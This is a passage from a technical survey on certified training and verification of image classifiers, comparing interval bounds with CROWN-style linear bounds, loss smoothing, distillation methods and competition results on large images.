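These results cover only the verification of networks already trained with IBP, so they don't show whether CROWN is a good bound to train on.

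### The paradox of certified training

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same networks with five bounds, without switching bounds during training. They measured tightness by how many images they could prove robust with each bound, across a range of perturbation sizes, on an ordinarily trained MNIST network. A higher figure means a tighter bound. The last two columns give verified errors for convolutional networks, at $\epsilon=0.3$ for MNIST and $8/255$ for CIFAR-10.

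| Bound used in training | Tightness | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 13.2% | 71.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 16.3% | 80.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 24.6% | 75.7% |
| Wong and Kolter's parallel lines | 3.00 | 30.2% | 77.2% |
| Full CROWN | 3.36 | 29.8% | out of memory |

Although IBP is the loosest bound, training with it gave the best results in five of the six combinations of dataset and network that Jovanović and colleagues tried. In the sixth, CROWN-IBP was ahead by 0.7 points.

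The most informative comparison is between IBP and hBox, which uses IBP's flat lines for unstable neurons but carries exact linear functions through everything else. This makes hBox provably tighter than IBP on every network, so it could not do worse if training always found the best possible weights. It did worse on every network tested, so training must have failed to find them.

Zhang and colleagues suspected that linear bounds constrain the weights too strongly. When they trained a small MNIST network with random projections, the second layer's weights grew with $\epsilon$ until about 0.2, then began to shrink. With CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing. Jovanović and colleagues examined how the bounds change as the weights change, and found two obstacles to gradient descent.

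### Jumps in the loss

The first obstacle is that the bound can jump when a weight changes by a tiny amount. Jovanović and colleagues give an example with a single weight $w$:

$$y=\max(0,\,x+w)+1,\qquad -1\le x\le 1.$$

For $w$ between $-1$ and 1, the neuron is unstable, with $l=w-1$ and $u=w+1$. The true minimum of $y$ is 1, and IBP gives exactly this bound. CROWN does too when $w\le 0$, because the least-area rule then sets the slope to 0. When $w>0$, the rule sets the slope to 1 and CROWN's lower bound becomes $w$, so the bound drops from 1 to 0 as $w$ passes zero.

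The gradient does not reflect this. At $w=0.1$, the bound is 0.1 and its gradient is 1. Reducing $w$ by 0.2 would raise the bound to 1, whereas extrapolating linearly from the gradient gives $-0.1$.

Fixing the slope at 0, as Lyu and colleagues recommend for verification, removes this jump but creates another. Suppose two neurons both compute $\max(0,x+w)$ and the output is their difference, which is always 0. While $w$ is below 1, both neurons are unstable and the lower bound is $-(1+w)$. At $w=1$, both become active, their contributions cancel, and the bound jumps from $-2$ to 0. Increasing $w$ lowers the bound until that jump, so just below $w=1$, following the gradient to raise the bound moves $w$ away from the value where it would improve.

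To test whether jumps alone can harm training, Jovanović and colleagues deliberately loosened IBP. One version widened every interval by a fixed amount. The others widened intervals by at most that amount, which made them tighter, but their widening jumped as the weights changed. With a maximum widening of 2 on each side, the fixed version had a verified error of 26.6% on MNIST. The version with the fewest jumps had 21.7%, and the one with the most had 88.7%, no better than a network that always answers "one". A tighter bound can therefore compensate for a few jumps but not for many.

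### Sensitivity to the weights

The other obstacle also affects Wong and Kolter's parallel lines, which change continuously. Suppose training shifts the first layer's weights by $\delta$ along some direction. As long as no neuron switches between active, inactive and unstable, IBP's bounds change in proportion to $\delta$.

Sloping lines make the bounds far more complicated functions of $\delta$. The upper line of an unstable neuron has slope $\frac{u}{u-l}$, and $\delta$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The next layer adds up many such fractions with different denominators, which produces a ratio of high-degree polynomials, and each later layer raises the degree further.

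For a network with two hidden layers of $M$ neurons, Jovanović and colleagues calculate a degree of at most $6M^2$ for CROWN and $2M^2+M$ for CROWN-IBP. With 100 neurons per layer, these limits are 60,000 and 20,100, compared with 1 for IBP. These are worst cases, and a high degree doesn't necessarily produce a rough curve. But it allows many local optima where gradient descent can get stuck, and plots of real networks' bounds show such optima.

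Jovanović and colleagues then tried to repair the bounds by systematically changing the lines. Removing one defect often made another worse, and no variant beat IBP.

### Smoothing the loss

Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, leave the bounds alone and change the loss. They replace the loss at the current weights with its average over random weights nearby:

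$$L_\sigma(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta+\eta)\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\sigma$ sets the size of the random changes. Averaging turns a jump into a steep but continuous slope and makes shallow local minima even shallower. Balauca and colleagues prove that the smoothed loss is continuous and has derivatives of every order. But if $\sigma$ is too large, averaging also flattens the minimum that training should reach.

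The average is impossible to compute exactly, so two methods are used to estimate it. The first evaluates the loss at 256 nearby sets of weights and infers the gradient from the differences. It needs no gradient of the bound, but training took more than a week on eight GPUs in some experiments. The second averages the gradients at just two nearby sets of weights, which only doubles the computation needed for training. It scales to larger networks, but the proof doesn't fully cover it because it can miss jumps, which don't affect the gradients on either side.

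The table gives verified errors for CNN5, a small convolutional network, using the two-sample method. CROWN here means full CROWN. MTL-IBP is a leading method that combines IBP with training on attacked images. Balauca and colleagues verified every network with the same complete verifier, so the differences in error come from training.

| Dataset and $\epsilon$ | IBP | MTL-IBP | CROWN | CROWN, smoothed |
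|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 4.18% | 3.75% | 4.05% | 2.85% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 54.64% | 46.19% | 46.84% | 45.09% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 86.08% | 81.93% | not given | 80.27% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 12.29% | 11.32% | not given | 12.96% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 70.88% | 70.38% | not given | 74.75% |

Smoothed CROWN gave the lowest verified error at the three small perturbations but did worse than plain IBP at the two large ones. Starting from weights trained with IBP lowered its error to 11.31% on MNIST and 70.75% on CIFAR-10, slightly better than IBP alone. Balauca and colleagues suggest that large perturbations leave many more neurons unstable, so a network needs the strong constraints of IBP to be verifiable at all.

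On CIFAR-10 at $2/255$, replacing IBP with unsmoothed CROWN lowered the error by 7.8 points, and adding smoothing lowered it by another 1.75. The paradox therefore doesn't always hold. Jovanović and colleagues observed it at large perturbations, and Balauca and colleagues reproduced it at smaller ones only on two much smaller networks. IBP beat unsmoothed CROWN by about one point on the larger network and by 14 points on the other, which has only about 1,100 weights.

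Older results agree. At $2/255$, Zhang and colleagues kept the linear bounds throughout training and got a verified error of 46.03% on DM-large, compared with 55.19% for their best IBP network. They verified the CROWN-IBP network with the tighter bound, which could have favoured it. But when Lyu and colleagues retrained both networks and verified them with the same linear bounds, the gap was still more than nine points (45.04% and 54.38%).

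### The price of tight bounds

Smoothed CROWN took 2.2 GPU-hours per epoch for CNN5 on CIFAR-10, or about 350 GPU-hours for 160 epochs. On the same type of GPU, IBP took one hour in total and MTL-IBP took 3 hours and 10 minutes. At $2/255$, smoothed CROWN's verified error was 1.1 points lower than MTL-IBP's, but it needed about 110 times as much computation.

A trainer can use that computation to train a larger network instead. CNN7, which has 17.2 million weights, reached a verified error of 36.76% with MTL-IBP at $2/255$. The best result with smoothed CROWN was 40.66%, on a network with 1.25 million weights. Balauca and colleagues expect tight bounds to help on CNN7 as well, but computing them on a network that large was too demanding to try.

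### Training methods in 2026

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, write that all the current leading certified training methods combine IBP with training on attacked images. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, calls IBP the most successful bound for training.

One such method, CC-IBP, uses this mixture in place of each margin:

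$$(1-\alpha)\,(\text{margin on the attacked image})+\alpha\,(\text{lower bound from IBP}).$$

In this formula, $\alpha$ is a fixed weight between 0 and 1, not the slope of a line. The attacked margin is usually higher than the proven minimum, so the mixture isn't a valid lower bound and the training loss can't be used to prove robustness. That is acceptable because a complete verifier with tighter bounds, such as linear ones, checks the network after training, so the IBP term only has to make the network easy enough to verify.

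The newest work changes the attack term and keeps IBP. De Palma trains a teacher network on attacked images, then trains a second network to imitate the values in the teacher's last hidden layer. Melis and colleagues train the second network to imitate the teacher's class probabilities instead. In their tests, this gave verified errors up to 5.4 points lower than imitating hidden values. Their method needs an attack, an IBP pass and one extra forward pass through the teacher, but no backward bounding pass.

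### Where cheaper linear bounds would help

Reducing the time and memory that linear bounds need would change little at large perturbations, where full CROWN trained worse networks than IBP. Linear bounds are useful mainly while $\epsilon$ is rising, and loss fusion already makes them practical in that phase.

Linear bounds have more to gain over intervals when perturbations are small, but loss fusion saves almost nothing in full CROWN, which spends most of its time bounding hidden neurons. The much higher verified error of fused CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at $2/255$ suggests that fusion can also loosen the bounds in this setting, where tightness matters.

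A faster way to bound hidden neurons would therefore help training more than further reducing computation at the output. On CNN5, it would have to make smoothed CROWN about 110 times faster to match MTL-IBP's training time. MTL-IBP is not an alternative to tighter bounds in verification, where the weights are already fixed and no optimiser has to follow the bound's gradient.

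## What still blocks large images?

Loss fusion, patches and chunked rows make it practical to compute some linear bounds even for images of 224 by 224 pixels, but those bounds are often too loose to prove anything. Researchers have trained with linear bounds on shrunken ImageNet photographs, whereas verifiers have handled full-size photographs, in some cases with only a few pixels allowed to change.

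### Training on ImageNet

Xu and colleagues trained their ImageNet classifier on photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels and cropped to 56 by 56. Each input has 9,408 numbers, a sixteenth as many as a 224 by 224 image. Each pixel could change by 1/255, which is one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

The network misclassified 83.77% of unperturbed test images and 89.74% of attacked ones. It was provably correct on 8.73% of images (a verified error of 91.27%), compared with 6.13% for an earlier IBP network by Gowal and colleagues.

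Loose bounds at test time explain little of this error. The attack found real misclassifications, so even a perfect verifier could lower the verified error by at most 1.5 points, to 89.74%. Loose bounds probably do more harm during training, which has to find weights that make the bounds tight and may sacrifice much accuracy to do so.

Verified errors have since fallen on Tiny-ImageNet, whose images are also 64 by 64. The best network of Xu and colleagues had a verified error of 84.14% at $\epsilon=1/255$. Ladner and colleagues list one with 71.65% among the networks behind a 2026 competition benchmark. However, that network was trained with MTL-IBP, and linear bounds were used only to verify it afterwards, when alpha,beta-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per image.

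### Verifying full-size photographs

Verifiers have worked with much larger inputs. One benchmark, in use since 2022, runs VGG-16, which has 138 million weights, on full-size ImageNet photographs. Its 18 problems allow changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input numbers, and the time limit averages 20 minutes per problem.

The run times in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) show that four tools solved several of the first 11 problems. Ten of the 11 ended in a proof and one in a counterexample.

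| Tool | Solved, of 11 | Shortest time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| alpha,beta-CROWN | 11 | 7.2 s | 164 s |
| nnenum | 10 | 27.6 s | 983 s |
| MN-BaB | 6 | 1.7 s | 353 s |
| VeriNet | 6 | 11.0 s | 742 s |

alpha,beta-CROWN took between 7 and 8 seconds on seven of the problems, and much of that was probably spent loading the network. The times come without the number of pixels that could change, so a fast proof may concern only a few of them.

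The problem is far easier when only a few pixels can change. If one pixel changes, it affects a block of 3 by 3 positions (576 neurons) in the first convolution's output and 5 by 5 positions (1,600 neurons) in the second's. Every other neuron in these layers stays constant, so it needs no row in the coefficient matrix. The second layer's coefficients then take 3.7 MB with patches, whereas a dense matrix for all its neurons would take terabytes. The affected block keeps growing, and by the last convolution it is about 12 positions wide in a 14 by 14 feature map. But that layer has only about 100,000 neurons, compared with 3.2 million in each of the first two.

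Besides its GPU machines, the 2026 competition offered one with 256 GB of RAM and no GPU. nnenum, which tracks sets of reachable values instead of propagating linear bounds, ran on that machine. Its developers had changed how it handles convolutions to save memory. Ladner and colleagues do not report how much memory each tool used.

A benchmark from the aerospace company Collins has the largest input in the 2026 competition, with 1.2 million numbers, about as many as in a 640 by 640 colour image. alpha,beta-CROWN scored the maximum 100 points on each of the six benchmarks in the extended track, including this one, so no tool did better on it. However, a counterexample earns as many points as a proof, so the score does not show that linear bounds proved anything at this size. VGG-16 has the next largest input, with 150,528 numbers, and no other benchmark with a listed input size exceeds about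 12,000.

### Why an affordable bound can be useless

Under a per-pixel perturbation, concretization subtracts $\epsilon\,\|a\|_1$, where $\|a\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute coefficients of all $d$ inputs. If the network were the linear function with coefficients $a$, an attacker could lower the output by exactly this amount, so the subtraction itself adds no error. Larger images also give a real attacker more pixels to change. A 224 by 224 photograph has 49 times as many inputs as a CIFAR-10 image. If the Euclidean length of $a$ stays the same and its entries remain similar in size to one another, $\|a\|_1$ is 7 times as large.

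Looseness comes from the relaxations, whose errors also add up over the inputs. A toy network shows how. Let $x_i$ be the change to input $i$, between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. For each input the network has two identical neurons, $a_i=b_i=\max(0,x_i)$, and its output is

$$y=10+\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i).$$

The two neurons always cancel, so $y$ is always 10. For a lower bound, CROWN replaces $a_i$ with its lower line $\alpha x_i$ and $b_i$ with its upper line $\tfrac12(x_i+\epsilon)$. Each pair then contributes

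$$\left(\alpha-\tfrac12\right)x_i-\tfrac12\,\epsilon.$$

The best slope is $\alpha=\tfrac12$, which removes $x_i$ but leaves a loss of $\epsilon/2$ per input. With a slope of 0 or 1, concretization subtracts another $\epsilon/2$. The table gives the resulting lower bounds on $y$ for $\epsilon=1/255$.

| Image side | $d$ | True minimum | Best slopes | Slopes of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3,072 | 10 | 4.0 | −2.0 |
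| 64 | 12,288 | 10 | −14.1 | −38.2 |
| 224 | 150,528 | 10 | −285 | −580 |

Even at 224 by 224, the backward pass carries only one 1.2 MB row. The intermediate bounds are exact, and no choice of slopes improves on the values in the fourth column. The bound is easy to compute but gives no useful information about the network.

The loss need not grow this quickly in real networks. If the weight on each pair shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$, the loss would grow only as $\sqrt d$, and if it shrank as $1/d$, the loss would not grow at all. The $\epsilon/2$ terms cannot cancel, though, because each one lowers the bound.

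Splitting the input box would remove the error, since both neurons of a pair are stable once the sign of $x_i$ is fixed. At 64 by 64, a proof would require splitting 7,189 of the inputs, which produces $2^{7189}$ smaller boxes. *GEAR* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of splitting with linear bound propagation to solve general optimisation problems, and solved 421 of 505 within three minutes each. It accepts a looser bound on each box so that a GPU can process many boxes at once. The paper reports that this helps on problems of low and moderate dimension, but not on large structured ones.

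### How depth makes it worse

The toy network has one hidden layer, so interval arithmetic bounds its neurons exactly. In a deep network, intervals widen at every layer. We can roughly estimate this widening for a convolutional network whose weights are random and scaled in the usual way to keep typical neuron inputs near 1.

With 3 by 3 kernels and 64 channels, each neuron computes a weighted sum of 576 values. The weights average about 0.047 in absolute value, so their absolute values add up to about 27. ReLU roughly halves the average width of the intervals, so the half-width grows by a factor of about 13.5 per layer. Starting from $\epsilon=1/255$, the half-width grows as follows.

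| Layer | Half-width of a neuron's interval |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 57 |
| 5 | 770 |

By the third layer, the intervals are several times wider than the neurons' typical inputs, so nearly every neuron looks unstable. Randomly raising or lowering every pixel by 1/255 would shift the same neurons' inputs by only about 0.006. An adversarial change would shift them further, but probably by much less than 4.

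CROWN-IBP must relax each ReLU over these intervals. For an interval from $-4$ to 4, the upper line passes through 2 at the centre, where the ReLU is 0, and the next layer adds up hundreds of such errors. Full CROWN delays the problem by computing narrower intervals, but it needs the backward passes that CROWN-IBP avoids.

The growth per layer depends on the number of connections, not on the size of the image. Larger images increase the total growth indirectly, because their classifiers tend to have more layers. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers, while many of the CIFAR-10 networks in this field have two to four. Certified training counteracts this growth.

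### SDP-CROWN

When the attacker's total change has a limited Euclidean length, ordinary bound propagation adds a further error. It constructs the lines around each ReLU from a separate interval for each neuron, so it treats a ball of radius $\rho$ as the surrounding box. In $n$ dimensions, the corners of that box are $\sqrt n\,\rho$ from the centre, which is about 55 times the radius for a CIFAR-10 image.

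Semidefinite programming (SDP) avoids this by describing how neurons vary together, but it needs a matrix of $n^2$ numbers for a layer of $n$ neurons, and its running time grows roughly as $n^3$. *SDP-CROWN* uses SDP theory to derive a better linear bound without solving the full SDP. It keeps the slopes that alpha-CROWN chose and recalculates only the constant term, since the bound now only has to hold inside the ball, not throughout the box. This adds one tuned parameter $\lambda$ per layer.

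A sum of ReLUs shows the gain. Suppose the quantity to be bounded from below is $-\sum_i\max(0,x_i)$, with $x$ in a ball of radius $\rho$ around zero. The usual upper lines give

$$-\sum_i\max(0,x_i)\;\ge\;-\tfrac12\sum_i x_i-\tfrac12\,n\rho.$$

$\max(0,x_i)$ equals $\tfrac12(x_i+|x_i|)$, and inside the ball the sum of the $|x_i|$ can't exceed $\sqrt n\,\rho$. The constant $\tfrac12 n\rho$ can therefore shrink to $\tfrac12\sqrt n\,\rho$. The SDP-CROWN formula gives the same constant with the best $\lambda$. After concretization, the bound is $-\sqrt n\,\rho$, the exact minimum. With 3,072 inputs, the usual lines give a bound 28 times as far below zero.

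This is the best case, because the constant can improve by at most a factor of $\sqrt n$. The largest network in the experiments is a CIFAR-10 classifier with about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million weights. At a Euclidean radius of 8/255, SDP-CROWN proved 63.5% of images robust, taking an average of 73 seconds per image, while alpha-CROWN proved 2.5% and beta-CROWN, which adds branch and bound, proved 5%.

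This result is limited evidence about large images for two reasons. First, a total change of 8/255, measured as Euclidean distance and spread evenly over 3,072 numbers, alters each by about a seventh of a brightness level, far less than the per-pixel perturbations in most experiments. Second, training had kept the network's Lipschitz constant small, meaning its output cannot change much faster than its input. Multiplying together a simple limit for each layer was enough to prove 47.5% of the images robust in about a second.

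### Affine-image propagation

On networks without this special training, SDP-CROWN loses much of its advantage. It encloses each layer's possible values in an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the neurons. A weight matrix usually tilts and flattens this ellipsoid, so SDP-CROWN has to enclose the result in a new aligned one. For example, if two neurons always have nearly equal values, their joint values form a thin diagonal ellipse. An aligned ellipse around it also contains points where the two values differ widely.

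*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tilted shape by recording it as the image of the previous layer's ellipsoid under the weight matrix $W$. The line below the ReLUs only has to be valid on that image. The method also tunes the slopes freely, whereas SDP-CROWN takes them from alpha-CROWN.

Checking that a line is valid on the tilted shape normally requires checking the eigenvalues of a large matrix of the form $W^\top\Lambda W$, where $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix of tuned numbers. Chiu and colleagues replace this eigenvalue condition with a simpler one that implies it: in every row, the diagonal entry plus a weighted sum of the absolute values of the other entries must stay below a limit. For a convolution, the matrix entry for a pair of inputs can be nonzero only if some kernel window covers both. With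 3 by 3 kernels, each input therefore has nonzero entries only for inputs within a 5 by 5 block of positions, and a GPU can compute these entries without writing out the whole matrix.

The table gives the share of images that each method proved robust and its average time per image. The attack column gives an upper limit on the share that any verifier could prove robust.

| Network and radius | Attack | alpha-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine image | With branch and bound |
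|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training, 0.15 | 98% | 3%, 2.3 s | 42%, 8.4 s | 69%, 10.1 s | 86.5%, 26.7 s |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, 8/255 | 75.5% | 5%, 2.3 s | 34.5%, 7.4 s | 51.5%, 21.1 s | 61.5%, 40.3 s |
| CIFAR-10, trained on attacks, 32/255 | 63.5% | 0.5%, 2.5 s | 9%, 8.0 s | 39.5%, 24.6 s | 49%, 49.1 s |
| CIFAR-10, small Lipschitz constant, 8/255 | 72.5% | 2.5%, 11.1 s | 63.5%, 38.5 s | 66.5%, 7.7 s | 70.5%, 14.3 s |

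On the first three networks, the new method took 4 to 10 times as long as alpha-CROWN and up to three times as long as SDP-CROWN. The extra time is modest given that the proof rate rose from almost zero to between 40% and 69%.

The last row is the 65,000-neuron network from the SDP-CROWN experiments, but it doesn't test the tilted shapes. Chiu and colleagues left them out on networks with small Lipschitz constants, where the simpler ball was already nearly tight, so the gain on those networks comes mainly from better slopes. They used the tilted shape only for the first layer of the other networks, which have at most about 6,200 hidden neurons.

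The method also extends to per-pixel boxes in theory, but the experiments cover only Euclidean perturbations. The gain is still unknown for the per-pixel perturbations used in the ImageNet and VGG-16 experiments.

### Which limit comes first

Full CROWN runs out of memory first. It exceeded 12 GB on networks of ordinary width for CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller than 224 by 224. Patches and chunks let larger problems fit in memory during verification, but chunks help little in training, which has to keep the matrices to compute gradients.

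For CROWN-IBP with loss fusion, loose bounds become an obstacle before memory does. VGG-16 has about 13.5 million convolutional neurons, so storing one number for each takes 54 MB per image, or 5.4 GB for a batch of 100. Xu and colleagues found that fused training used 2.3 to 4.2 times as much memory as ordinary training. At those ratios, full-size ImageNet training would need very roughly 12 to 23 GB, which fits on a few ordinary GPUs. However, the intervals would be too wide to be useful after a few layers unless training made the weights very restrictive, and the 56 by 56 experiment already had a standard error of 84%.

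Verifiers that tune slopes and use branch and bound usually run out of time before they run out of memory. On Tiny-ImageNet, alpha,beta-CROWN settled 177 of the 200 competition problems within 100 seconds each, 139 of them with a proof. SuperSimple, which tunes slopes but never splits a problem, proved none, though this may be partly because it ran without a GPU.

Time can become the limit well before images are large. alpha,beta-CROWN tried to verify 60,000 images across six of the networks behind the benchmark of hard certified-training problems, and it reached its 1,000-second limit on 2,994. Those attempts alone took about 35 days of computing without producing an answer. Most of them involved CIFAR-10, whose inputs have only 3,072 numbers, at $\epsilon=2/255$. In that setting, the verifier timed out on 14% of images for the wider of two networks.
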